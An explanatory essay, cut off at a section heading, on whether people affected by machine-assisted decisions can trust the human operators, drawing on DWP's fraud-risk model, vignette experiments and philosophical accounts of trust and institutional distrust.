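# Trust in Human Operators of Algorithmic Decision Systems

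## The people and machines involved in a decision

A machine-assisted decision is a decision about a person in which software contributes something and a human has the final say, at least formally. Doctors read scans that software has already marked, judges set bail with a risk score in the file, and recruiters work down lists of applicants that a program has ranked. Under full automation, the software decides without human involvement in the individual case. This difference is important in law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" and lists human intervention among the safeguards for people subject to them. The human is meant to be competent and have the authority to change the result. Whether the people affected rely on that human, and whether they should, are separate questions.

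### A flag on a benefits claim

Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office opens a file, finds a fraud-risk flag on it and has to decide whether to stop the payment. The claimant, whose rent may depend on the decision, is the affected person. In other settings the affected person is a patient, job applicant or defendant, and some papers use the term "decision subject". The caseworker is the operator, the person who uses, checks or supervises the software in a particular case and can change its result. The software that produced the flag is the system. The agency that put it to use is the deployer, and the organisation that built it is the developer (roughly what the EU's AI Act calls the "provider"). The deployer and developer, rather than the caseworker, probably chose the software and the score at which a flag appears. The claimant will probably never meet anyone from either organisation.

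Britain has a real system much like this one. New claimants of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover the wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent, and high-risk requests go to an employee who approves or declines them. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, this employee gets no risk rating and does not learn that a model made the referral. DWP also mixes in a random sample of low-risk requests to guard against confirmation bias. The tool's entry in the government's register of algorithms, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, lists no outside supplier, so DWP is both developer and deployer.

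Hiding the flag prevents employees from deferring to the model's score, but it also prevents them from allowing for the model's weaknesses. In 2024–25 the model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but staff confirmed fraud in the older group's referrals at only 0.58 times the younger group's rate. An employee who knew this might be more doubtful about an older claimant's referral. The model's measured accuracy also depends on employees' judgement, because DWP counts a referral as correct when the employee refuses the payment.

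In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to Parliament, DWP's most senior civil servant wrote that staff had refused around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years (Schofield, 2025). DWP withholds the scale of the model's use, so outsiders cannot work out how often staff disagreed with it. DWP says in its assessment that there is "always a human intervention and decision". This is true of the requests the model flags, but according to the same assessment, other requests go through automatically.

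### What the operator sees and can change

Software could enter the caseworker's office in six main ways.

| Arrangement | What the caseworker sees | What the caseworker can change |
|---|---|---|
| The system informs | A summary of the file, with no view on fraud | The whole decision |
| It recommends before the caseworker has judged | The flag, then the file | The decision, by following or rejecting the flag |
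| It recommends afterwards | The file, then the flag | Their own provisional decision |
| The caseworker approves each output | A finished proposal to stop the payment | The proposal, which has no effect until they sign |
| The caseworker monitors many cases | A dashboard, with unusual cases marked | Any decision they catch; the rest stand |
| A person reviews only on complaint | The cases in which a claimant objected | A decision that has already taken effect |

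A machine is least involved in a decision when it only supplies information. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, reports a tool for the "Summarization of Clinical Data" (GovExec, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). Doctors can draw their own conclusions from such a summary, but they will miss whatever it leaves out if they read nothing else.

When software makes a recommendation, it matters whether people see it before or after forming their own judgment. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls these workflows "AI-first" and "human-first". Many US courts are AI-first, since the judge receives a pretrial risk score along with the case file. Older cancer-detection software for mammograms was human-first, since radiologists read the images unaided before looking at the software's marks. Earlier experiments suggest that people are faster and more confident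 when the recommendation comes first, but less likely to accept a wrong one when they have to commit to a judgment beforehand.

For approval and monitoring, Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, suggest asking what happens if the human does nothing. If the system then cannot produce a decision, the human is a "gate". If it produces one anyway, and the human can only prevent, modify or override it, the human is a "switch". Physicians who must approve each software-drafted reply to a patient before it goes out are gates. An officer who watches automated passport barriers is a switch, because the barriers open on a successful match unless the officer steps in. When the caseworker in the benefits office is off sick, a proposal to stop a payment waits if the caseworker's role is a gate, but the payment stops on schedule if it is a switch.

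When review happens only on complaint, a person becomes involved later still. Online lenders can refuse an application with no human involved, and an applicant in the EU may then ask for a person to review the refusal. Even here, the line between automated and machine-assisted decisions is unclear. Baum and Laux note that in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

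An operator can hold any of these positions without doing anything useful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of every decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows. Monitoring saves time but requires vigilance that people do not sustain. A manager who reviews only aggregate performance can cover a vast number of cases but will be late to notice harm to any one claimant.

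*Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that what operators in public services see also depends on which cases someone chooses to send them. Even an excellent caseworker who receives only flagged claims will never catch a fraud the system missed. DWP's random sample of low-risk requests is one remedy. Reviewing cases only after a complaint has the opposite problem, since it misses every claimant who was wronged but did not complain.

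General-purpose AI, the kind that writes and reasons in ordinary language, makes it harder for people to check a system's output. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that a narrow tool leaves the human a distinct job: to add context, weigh the tool's known strengths and weaknesses, and decide. A general-purpose model can do the analysis itself. If the caseworker receives a three-page assessment of the claim instead of a flag, they can find a mistake in it only by already knowing the right analysis or by working it out afresh, which takes the time the tool was meant to save. The argument is strong for long analytical documents but weaker where a quick check against the file exposes the error, such as a wrong date of birth.

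Laws and sales brochures tend to use one phrase, "human in the loop", for all six arrangements. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that the phrase reassures people without specifying what the human does. The objection is fair, because a claimant told that "a person was involved" cannot know whether that person read the file.

### How common such decisions are

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). The survey's chart shows that 72% of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question on AI use named at least one use they had taken up, up from 48% in 2024. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, says 81% "use AI in their practices", but that figure includes another 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered.

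Most of these physicians used AI, mainly for paperwork. About 39% used it for summaries of research and standards of care, 30% for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% for summaries of patients' charts and 19% for draft replies to patients. Only 17% used it for assistive diagnosis, the use closest to the caseworker's flag, up from 12% two years earlier. The respondents were volunteers reporting their own use, and the association did not check their answers against what hospitals had installed.

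The US federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI. Agencies classed 445 of them, or 12.3%, as "high-impact", according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The label applies when an AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The inventory counts tools regardless of how many cases each one affects, and it excludes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

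The definition probably leaves out many machine-assisted decisions. *Use of artificial intelligence in the federal hiring process*, guidance from the government's personnel office (OPM), says that an output is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the result. On that reading, a tool is less likely to appear among the 445 if its operators are conscientious.

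### Three questions that come apart

The claimant may trust the caseworker, in the sense of being willing to depend on the caseworker's judgement. They may also expect the caseworker to answer for the result if the payment is wrongly stopped. Whether the caseworker merits either attitude is a separate question.

People don't necessarily trust, blame and expect explanations from the same party. A claimant may think the caseworker careless and still insist that the caseworker explain the decision. A patient may trust a doctor completely and blame the software company when the diagnosis turns out wrong. These attitudes also don't determine how much trust or blame the operator deserves. A caseworker may be very skilled at reading files but know nothing about the system's error rate. That caseworker deserves trust as a judge of claims but much less trust as a check on the software, and it may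 be unfair to blame them for an error they couldn't have noticed.

Physicians in the AMA survey ranked seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability frameworks ranked highest, with 31% putting them first. In the same survey, 27% said they had received no AI training from any source.

### How to read the experiments

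Most of the evidence on what affected people think comes from vignette experiments, in which researchers write a short scenario, produce versions that differ in one or a few features, and ask people to rate what they have read. For example, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) used a scenario about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals. In half of the versions, a civil servant considered the system's output and decided whether to send the owner a warning; in the other half, the system decided alone. The versions also differed in whether the system applied rules or calculated a probability, and in whether its data were public, which made eight versions in total (a "2×2×2" design).

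Each of the 223 participants read one randomly assigned version, which makes this a between-subjects design. Because the groups differ only by chance and by the text they read, a large enough gap between their average ratings is evidence that the text caused it. In a within-subjects design, each person reads and compares several versions. This detects smaller differences but also shows participants what the researchers are interested in. The choice of design can change the result. Yurrita and colleagues describe an earlier study by Nagtegaal in which people preferred a human with an algorithm to a human alone for complex tasks when they saw both options side by side, but not when each person saw only one. Claimants usually encounter one arrangement, so the between-subjects result is the better guide to their reaction.

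Participants then say how far they agree with a set of statements. Yurrita and colleagues coded the answers from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree) and averaged the answers to five statements into a score for benevolence, meaning goodwill towards the person affected. The average score was −0.49 when a civil servant decided with the system's help and −1.68 when the system decided alone.

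Is a gap of 1.19 points large? That depends on how much people within each group disagree, which the standard deviation measures: 1.49 and 1.17 here. Cohen's d divides the gap by a pooled standard deviation. If the groups are about the same size, the calculation is:

pooled standard deviation = √((1.49² + 1.17²) / 2) ≈ 1.34

d = (−0.49 − (−1.68)) / 1.34 ≈ 0.89

By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the civil-servant version would give a higher score than a random reader of the system-only version a little under three times in four. Because d measures only the difference between the averages, it does not show that both were below zero. The typical participant therefore saw the civil servant with the system as lacking in goodwill, though less so than the system alone.

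Rating an imagined civil servant or doctor is also very different from dealing with a real one. The participant loses no money and takes no medicine. A real patient may have known the doctor for years. Patients show trust by accepting treatment or disclosing an embarrassing symptom, and claimants show distrust by appealing. Yurrita and colleagues wrote their scenario in the third person so that self-interest in the outcome would not affect the ratings. This helps isolate a cause, but real claimants do have an interest in the outcome.

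The vignette also states that the civil servant evaluates the output and uses their own judgement, which is what is most in doubt outside the laboratory. Participants are therefore rating an operator who does the job properly. Their ratings can show what people expect of such an operator, but only records of real operators at work can show how often caseworkers use their own judgement when the system flags a case.

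## What it means to trust the person who uses the machine

A claimant with rent to pay depends on the caseworker handling the claim, whether or not the claimant trusts them. Philosophers distinguish dependence from trust, and the difference affects what the claimant can fairly expect of the caseworker and what kind of complaint makes sense when a decision goes wrong.

### Trust and reliance

Relying on something means acting on the assumption that it will perform as needed. People rely on alarm clocks, bridges and each other's habits. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), mentions Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down. For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's good will. People who trust someone accept that this person could harm them through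 malice or indifference, but do not expect it. Shoppers who count on security guards to deter poisoners can still rely on the food, but they no longer trust their fellow customers.

Baier also suggests that people usually trust someone with a particular thing they care about, and leave that person some discretion in looking after it. The question "Do you trust your caseworker?" is therefore incomplete. A claimant might trust the caseworker to keep bank statements private but not to judge the claimant's honesty.

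The philosopher Katherine Hawley rejected the idea that good will separates trust from reliance, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains. On her account, trusting people to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet that commitment. Distrusting them means believing they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* gives the example of friends buying us champagne five days a week. Nobody relies on friends for that, but it would be strange to say we distrust them.

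This account suits public officials better than Baier's does, since a claimant needs the caseworker to do what the job commits them to, not to feel affection. The DWP staff who decide on advances do not learn that a model referred the case. They have undertaken to assess the request, but they can't have undertaken to check a model they don't know about, so a claimant who trusts them to catch its mistakes is relying on a commitment that nobody made. Baier's account gives a similar result for a different reason. She proposes that proper trust should survive both parties becoming aware of it, and that the trusted person should have had some chance to refuse it.

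Baier wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later philosophers treated every breach of trust as a betrayal. The milder term is useful here. A tired caseworker who misreads a payslip has let the claimant down, while one who promises to read new evidence and then throws it away has done something closer to betrayal.

Software can't make a promise or break one. Hawley writes in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017) that it is always a mistake to trust a tent, although if the tent leaks we might resent the person who promised to mend it. Similarly, a claimant can sensibly resent a developer who promised to test a fraud score and didn't, but not the score itself.

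Trust is the claimant's attitude toward the caseworker, whereas trustworthiness is a quality that makes the caseworker deserve it. People often trust con artists and fail to trust some scrupulous officials.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Most experiments borrow their definition of trust from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, based on the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Being willing to take a risk is different from taking it. People may cooperate with someone they distrust because they have no alternative. Many benefit claimants are in this position, so handing over three months of bank statements is poor evidence that a claimant trusts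 the person who asked for them.

Mayer and colleagues name three qualities that make someone seem trustworthy. One is ability, the skills that give a person influence within a specific domain. It does not automatically carry over to other domains. Their example is a technical specialist whom a firm trusts with analysis but not with an important customer. A caseworker who knows benefits law thoroughly and is good at spotting a forged tenancy agreement has domain expertise. Knowledge of the system is a separate ability. It means knowing what the fraud model does, how often it is wrong and for which claimants.

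Benevolence means wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any selfish motive. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a mentor who helps a protégé without having to. This fits a family doctor fairly well but is awkward for a caseworker, who has hundreds of claimants and shouldn't be especially attached to any of them. A caseworker's benevolence is better understood as taking each claimant's interests seriously, for instance by phoning before stopping a payment. Claimants may not expect much of it. In a study by Yurrita and colleagues, participants gave a below-neutral goodwill score to a civil servant who used a system.

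Integrity means holding to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Consistency alone isn't enough, since a caseworker could consistently refuse every flagged request, or refuse requests until the monthly savings target is met. Claimants could accept a principle such as "apply the same test to everyone and record the reasons", even when the decision goes against them.

A perceived lack of any one of these qualities can undermine trust, though Mayer and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. They also propose that integrity matters most at the start of a relationship, because evidence of benevolence takes time to gather. If so, a claimant who speaks to a caseworker once, or never, has to rely on signs of integrity and ability, and on a general tendency to trust or distrust people. This extrapolates from their model, which was built for two identifiable people inside an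 organisation, while a claimant often doesn't know who made the decision.

### Depending on people one cannot check

The philosopher John Hardwig gave the standard answer to why anyone would trust an expert whose work they cannot assess. As Almassi (2007) recounts in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Hardwig observed that he had no evidence for many of his beliefs and could not collect it, because the world is too large and his time and intellect too limited. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that such beliefs can still be rational. A patient may have no evidence that a shadow on a scan is harmless but have good reason to believe that the radiologist has such evidence. Hardwig thought this was enough to make the belief rational, and that a layperson who insisted on working everything out alone would often be less rational than one who deferred. Philosophers still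 discuss how a belief held in this way could amount to knowledge, the subject of Kappel's *Believing on Trust* (2014).

A patient defers to a radiologist, who may in turn defer to a program whose reliability the radiologist knows only from the developer's tests. Hardwig's reasoning can extend to this longer chain of deference only if the radiologist has good reason to believe the program. A radiologist who accepts the program's output without such a reason gives the patient no more than the program alone would have.

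In a 2001 article, Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might have for choosing between experts who disagree. All five apply to a caseworker, but the use of software weakens or complicates each of them.

| Kind of evidence | What a claimant might find out | How the software complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's arguments | Whether the decision letter gives reasons that fit the facts | The letter may only restate the system's output |
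| Agreement from other experts | Whether a second caseworker reaches the same result | Both may have followed the same flag |
| Credentials and others' appraisals | The caseworker's training and qualifications | These may cover benefits law but not the tool |
| Interests and biases | Whether the office has savings targets | The developer has interests too, and claimants rarely know them |
| Track record | How often appeals overturn the office's decisions | The record belongs to the person and the system together |

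Track records are the most useful evidence when outsiders can eventually see who was right. Goldman gives the example of an eclipse, which few people can predict but anyone can observe. Outsiders often can't check fraud flags this way, and the accuracy figures for DWP's model partly reflect decisions by DWP's own employees.

Goldman's treatment of agreement is especially relevant to machine-assisted decisions. A second opinion is evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 flagged claims include 20 frauds. A caseworker who reads the files confirms 18 of the 20 frauds and, by mistake, 16 of the 80 honest claims. That makes 34 confirmations, of which 18 are correct:

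probability of fraud after a careful confirmation = 18 / 34 ≈ 53%

probability of fraud after an automatic confirmation = 20 / 100 = 20%

The careful caseworker is 4.5 times as likely to confirm a flag on a fraudulent claim as on an honest one (90% against 20%), so the confirmation is evidence of fraud. When a caseworker confirms every flag, the confirmation adds no evidence beyond the flag itself, but an outsider who sees only the confirmation can't tell which kind of caseworker made it.

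Hawley notes that professional bodies can help with credentials by keeping incompetent people out and punishing misconduct, so that membership indicates competence. She adds that groups can encourage members to put loyalty to colleagues above honesty to outsiders.

Most people don't go through a list of evidence before trusting an operator. The sociologist Anthony Giddens argued in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990) that modern life depends on "abstract systems", such as medicine or air travel, which laypeople cannot inspect. They encounter these systems at "access points", where they deal with a person who represents the system. A calm flight attendant, for example, reassures passengers about engineering that the attendant had no part in. Giddens thought passengers ultimately trust the aviation system, though encounters with its staff can strengthen or damage that trust. A caseworker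 is an access point to the benefits agency and, increasingly, to its software.

A small interview study is consistent with this account. *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with seven people who develop or deploy AI and seven people affected by AI-assisted decisions in areas such as finance, law and medicine. It concludes that other people influenced trust in these systems more strongly than the systems' own features did. The study can't show how common this is, because it had only fourteen participants, recruited partly through friends and colleagues. But it suggests a risk in Giddens's arrangement: a reassuring doctor may raise a patient's confidence in a program the doctor has never had the chance to assess.

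The person at the access point may not be vouching for what they say. Hawley discusses spokespeople, who speak for an organisation without taking personal responsibility for the truth of the statement. A caseworker who tells a claimant "the department has found an inconsistency" may be acting as a spokesperson, whereas one who says "I've read your file and I think the dates don't match" has made an assertion that the claimant can hold them to. Claimants who wrongly assume that a spokesperson has examined the file will trust the caseworker for a judgement they never made.

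### The argument for trusting the operator

With these distinctions, the case for trusting operators can be put as a short argument:

1. The affected person cannot judge the system.
2. The operator can judge it.
3. The operator will act on that judgement, in the affected person's interest or by fair rules.
4. It is therefore reasonable for the affected person to trust the operator.

Premise 1 is mostly true of the system's workings and error rates, which agencies often keep to themselves. It is less true of what the system concludes about a particular person. If a model flags a claim because of savings in an account that belongs to the claimant's brother, the claimant is the person best placed to explain the mistake. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, complains that work on human oversight concentrates on the operator's judgement and pays less attention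 to whether the person subject to the decision has the opportunity to understand and question it. Ji is mainly concerned with major life choices, such as a career, but the complaint applies to benefits too, where a caseworker will sometimes learn more by ringing the claimant than by studying the score.

Premise 1 also supports the conclusion less than it appears to. It shows that affected people need somebody's help, which is no reason to trust whoever offers it. For example, Baier's shoppers kept buying food after the poisoning because they had to eat.

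Premise 2 is ambiguous because "judge the system" could mean judging the tool or judging its answer in one case. A good doctor may know little about the tool. For example, a radiologist who has read mammograms for twenty years may not know how often the software misses cancers in dense breast tissue, or whether its developer tested it on scanners like the hospital's. The radiologist depends on the developer for this information, much as the patient depends on the radiologist. Over a quarter of the physicians in the AMA survey had received no AI training.

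Judging only the tool's answer may be enough when the operator can reach an independent view from the same evidence. A radiologist can look at the marked area of the scan, and a caseworker can compare a stated income with a payslip. The case for judging only the answer is much weaker when the tool is useful because it finds patterns that people cannot see. If software predicts a patient's deterioration from hundreds of small changes in their readings, a doctor who sees nothing wrong cannot tell whether the software is wrong or has detected something real. Knowing the software's record with similar patients would then help the doctor more than another year of clinical experience.

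The operator's ability may also decline. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee AI through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them that practice. A caseworker who has assessed a thousand claims unaided can notice an odd recommendation, but a new recruit who has only seen claims with a flag attached may never learn to. How fast this happens, and how often operators catch errors in the first place, are empirical questions, but a job title isn't enough to establish premise 2.

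Premise 3 concerns what operators do with their judgement. Malicious operators are a problem, but workload is probably a more common one. A caseworker who has to clear 60 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has seven and a half minutes for each. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, the caseworker can properly review at most 22 files. If the office also requires a written justification for every override but none for agreement, even a kind and conscientious person will agree with the system more often than the evidence warrants.

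The EU's AI Act partly recognises this problem by requiring the providers of high-risk systems to enable operators to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how a system's design and the context in which people use it cause the bias. The objection seems right, because the caseworker with 60 files could know all about automation bias and still have only seven and a half minutes to check each one.

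The phrase "in the affected person's interest or by fair rules" also covers two quite different roles. Patients expect their doctor to be on their side, but a defendant cannot expect this of a judge. A claimant can expect it of a caseworker only up to a point, because the caseworker also has duties to other claimants and to taxpayers. Benevolence therefore matters more to trust in doctors and integrity more to trust in judges, so an argument for trusting one profession may fail for another.

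Even if all three premises are true, the operator must also have the authority to change the result, or good judgement will make no difference. The affected person must also have some reason to believe the premises. Hardwig's patient defers rationally because the patient has grounds for thinking that the radiologist is competent. A claimant who knows only that "a person was involved" has no such grounds, so if their trust is well placed, it is only by luck. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* takes a compatible view of the AI Act, accepting human oversight as a necessary safeguard but objecting that the Act's version makes doubtful assumptions about human judgement, access to knowledge and institutional responsibility.

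The argument supports trust in some operators. It is strongest for a radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the software's marks, has time to do so, and works at a hospital that publishes its error rates. It is weakest for an official who receives a score without reasons and has a queue of cases to clear.

### Three caseworkers

Three imaginary caseworkers show how the concepts apply.

Suppose a caseworker signs every refusal the system proposes without opening the file, and the system is right 98% of the time. Claimants could rely on the result fairly safely, but they would be wrong to trust the caseworker, because the signature indicates a review that never took place. The caseworker may have plenty of ability but isn't using it, and signing without a review shows a lack of integrity even when the refusal is correct.

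We should judge the caseworker differently if managers set a quota that makes reading impossible. Mayer and colleagues describe a manager whose staff stop questioning the manager's integrity once they learn that the orders came from above. Hawley similarly says that people who follow orders under duress aren't displaying trustworthiness. The claimant's trust is still misplaced, but the complaint should go to whoever set the quota.

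Another caseworker reads every file and always agrees with the system. This caseworker is harder to judge, because the record looks just like that of the caseworker who signs files unread. Five hundred agreements might mean that the system was right every time, or that the caseworker reads each file looking for evidence to support the flag. No number of past agreements can establish what matters, which is whether the caseworker would have disagreed if the flag had been wrong.

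The agency could find out by slipping in some files with known errors. A caseworker who catches them deserves trust, and their agreement on other files is informative. A caseworker who reads carefully and still approves the errors has integrity and perhaps benevolence, but lacks the relevant ability. They can still tell the claimant what is in the file, but their reading doesn't protect the claimant against the system's mistakes.

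The last caseworker overrides the system on a hunch. Baier describes a similar case, in which a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting. The babysitter means well but is untrustworthy as a babysitter, because nobody entrusted them with the decor. The comparison is imperfect because an operator's job includes the power to override, so using it isn't overstepping in itself. Hunches can also be a form of skill. Someone who has handled thousands of tenancy agreements may sense that one is genuine before being able to explain why. But a hunch may also be a reaction to an accent, and the person who has it may not be able to tell the difference.

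The best test is what the caseworker does next. Ringing the landlord because of a hunch is good practice and may produce a reason that others can examine, whereas approving the claim on the hunch alone gives them nothing to examine. The successful claimant will probably be grateful and think the caseworker benevolent, but the next claimant, with identical papers and a less agreeable manner, may be refused. Such a generous caseworker lacks integrity in Mayer and colleagues' sense, because few claimants would accept the principle behind the two decisions.

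### Organising distrust

The discussion so far has assumed that trust in oversight depends on the qualities of individual operators. Johann Laux, a legal scholar who helped draw the distinction between gates and switches, instead argues in a 2023 article on institutionalised distrust that institutions should be designed as if overseers might fail, because they may lack competence or have bad incentives. Laux takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies produce trust by building distrust into their rules. Citizens can risk trusting officials because elections, courts and the separation of powers protect against abuses of office.

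Laux derives six principles for overseeing AI. In a benefits agency, they might work as follows:

- **Justification:** the agency tests whether its caseworkers can in fact catch the system's errors before it relies on them to do so.
- **Periodical mandates:** outside auditors rotate, so that they don't grow close to the organisations they audit.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide important cases together.
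- **Limited competence of institutions:** no single oversight body has all the power, and different bodies check one another.
- **Justiciability and accountability:** claimants can appeal and go to court.
- **Transparency:** the agency discloses what its overseers do and how well they perform.

Laux acknowledges that rotation removes auditors just as they become good at the work, and that groups can amplify their members' errors as well as cancel them out. He expects the principles to help reliably with bad incentives but is less certain about their effect on competence. This is a significant limitation because much of the trouble with premise 2 concerned competence. An appeal panel that knows no more about the fraud model than the caseworker did may repeat the caseworker's mistake.

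Another objection is psychological. Mayer and colleagues suggest that strong controls can prevent trust from developing, because good behaviour then looks like a response to the controls. Claimants who receive careful reasons may not be able to tell whether the caseworker wrote them out of respect for them or because an auditor will read them. Baier would say that a claimant who counts on the auditor is relying on the caseworker's fear of the auditor rather than trusting the caseworker.

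Laux, following Sztompka, would reply that people can trust an institution precisely because it builds in distrust of its staff. A claimant who knows that the agency tests its caseworkers, publishes the results and corrects its errors on appeal has good reason to expect a fair decision from a stranger. This answers much of the objection. Controls obscure a caseworker's motives, but tests and published error rates are still evidence of ability, which is more useful to a claimant who will never meet the caseworker than a guess about kindness.

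Hawley tentatively argues that we may not need a notion of trustworthiness for organisations, because the notion of reliability covers most of what we need. Individuals have no general duty to be reliable in whatever respects matter to others, so we need a special word for the cases where they do have such a duty. We can simply demand that public institutions be reliable. If an agency hides its error rates, the claimant can resent the officials who hid them, even without knowing their names. On this view, Laux's safeguards would justify relying on the agency, and claimants would lose little by no longer thinking of this as trust.

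People may trust an operator because safeguards appear to be in place, whether or not they work. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* points out that oversight under the AI Act is also meant to build trust and encourage adoption, and asks whether it might induce unwarranted trust. A hospital can announce that a doctor reviews every output without finding out whether the reviews do any good. Justification and transparency therefore matter most among Laux's six principles, because they require the institution to produce the evidence that Hardwig's layperson needs.

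Even with safeguards, people still have to trust the individual operator. Appeals protect only those who appeal, and a claimant who is ill or doesn't read English well may not. Auditors check only a sample of files. Between audits, the caseworker decides whether to make the phone call that would clear up a flag, and the claimant has no way of knowing whether anyone considered it.

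## Does adding a person to an automated decision raise trust?

Claimants cannot watch a caseworker at work, but the agency can tell them that one was involved. In several experiments, people trusted machine-assisted human decisions more than fully automated ones. Other experiments found no clear difference, possibly because of what the operator did in the scenario.

### Checking for illegal holiday rentals

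Yurrita and colleagues' study of holiday rentals is the most detailed of these. It used a system Amsterdam proposed in 2019 that would rank reports of illegally let homes to show enforcement staff which to investigate first. The city had not deployed the system when the study came out.

The researchers first interviewed 21 people who rent homes to tourists, most of them in the Netherlands or Spain. Such people could one day receive a warning from a system like this. They generally liked the idea of using AI, with 12 mentioning efficiency and 13 the capacity to process data. But 19 of the 21 judged the decision-maker's ability partly by whether a civil servant took part, and eight thought civil servants could correct the AI's errors. One pointed out that a house might have an old licence and that databases go out of date.

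Thirteen interviewees also linked goodwill to having a person involved. They wanted someone who would listen, and one wanted to talk to "someone that can understand what I'm afraid of". On integrity, 20 interviewees cared about the basis for the decision, such as whether it cited a rule that the owner had broken, and nine cared about where the data came from.

The hypotheses for the eight-version experiment came from these answers. In that experiment, the non-public data were camera footage, and the 223 participants tried to see the case as the owner would, without facing a warning themselves.

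Adding the civil servant had a large effect on perceived ability. The researchers used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which puts all the ratings in order and checks whether one group's ratings tend to rank higher. An effect size called eta-squared (η²) then estimates how much of the variation in the ranks goes with the difference between groups. With H as the test statistic, k as the number of groups and n as the number of participants:

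η² = (H − k + 1) / (n − k)

For ability, η² = (72.01 − 2 + 1) / (223 − 2) ≈ 0.32

An effect size of 0.01 is commonly considered small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. The effect size for benevolence was 0.18, which is large, but the average benevolence rating stayed below the midpoint even with a civil servant involved.

The interviews suggested that people would see more integrity in a system that applied rules or used public data, but neither feature had a significant effect. The researchers chose their sample size to detect medium effects, so they could have missed a small benefit from either feature. An exploratory analysis suggested that adding the civil servant increased perceived integrity, but the researchers had not predicted this, so the finding needs to be replicated more than the other two do.

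Participants then rated the fairness of the whole process on a seven-point scale. In a regression that held the other ratings constant, each extra point of perceived ability was associated with 0.42 more points of fairness, and each extra point of perceived integrity with 0.63 more. Perceived benevolence made no significant difference once ability and integrity were included. A further analysis suggested that the civil servant raised fairness ratings by making the decision-maker seem more able and more principled.

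The evidence for the second half of that chain is weaker than for the first. Random assignment shows that the civil servant caused the higher ability ratings, but perceived ability was not itself randomly assigned, so the study can't show that it affected the fairness ratings. Participants may instead have judged the process fair first and then credited the civil servant with ability and integrity. Earlier research on employees and their managers, which Yurrita and colleagues cite, found that perceptions of trustworthiness and fairness influence each other.

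The comparison also changed two things at once. In the machine-assisted version, a civil servant was involved and the AI was a screening tool; in the other version, the AI's evaluation led straight to a warning letter. Participants may have liked having a civil servant involved, disliked giving the software the final say, or both. The letter was also only a first warning, and a claimant about to lose a month's rent might react differently.

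### Patients, applicants and the people who receive advice

In her 2021 experiment, *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"*, Naomi Aoki asked members of the Japanese public about using AI to prepare nursing-care plans. They trusted this use of AI more when told that humans would remain involved in the decision. This extends the finding to a more serious decision than a warning about a holiday flat, because a nursing-care plan affects someone's daily life for months. However, the participants were judging a public service in general, and an older person whose own plan cuts a weekly visit has more to lose by trusting the wrong party.

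In *Trust in hybrid human-automated decision-support* (2023), Kares and colleagues studied personnel selection and bonus payments in two experiments, with 170 and 154 participants. People trusted fully automated support less than human support, but they trusted support from a human and software together about as much as support from a human alone. Some participants received a preselection made up mostly of men, a sign of possible bias, and their reaction did not depend on whether a human, software or both had produced it.

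The participants in this study were using a preselection to make a decision, so they stood in for the manager rather than the applicant, who has different things at stake. Suppose 200 people apply for a job, 40 of them are well qualified, and the manager wants to interview ten. A screening tool could wrongly reject 30 of the 40 and still leave the manager with ten well-qualified candidates. The manager would have good reason to rely on the tool even though the 30 rejected applicants could rightly complain about it. The experiment therefore shows that people who receive advice prefer some human involvement in producing it, but it can't show whether applicants feel the same way.

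### When the person makes no difference

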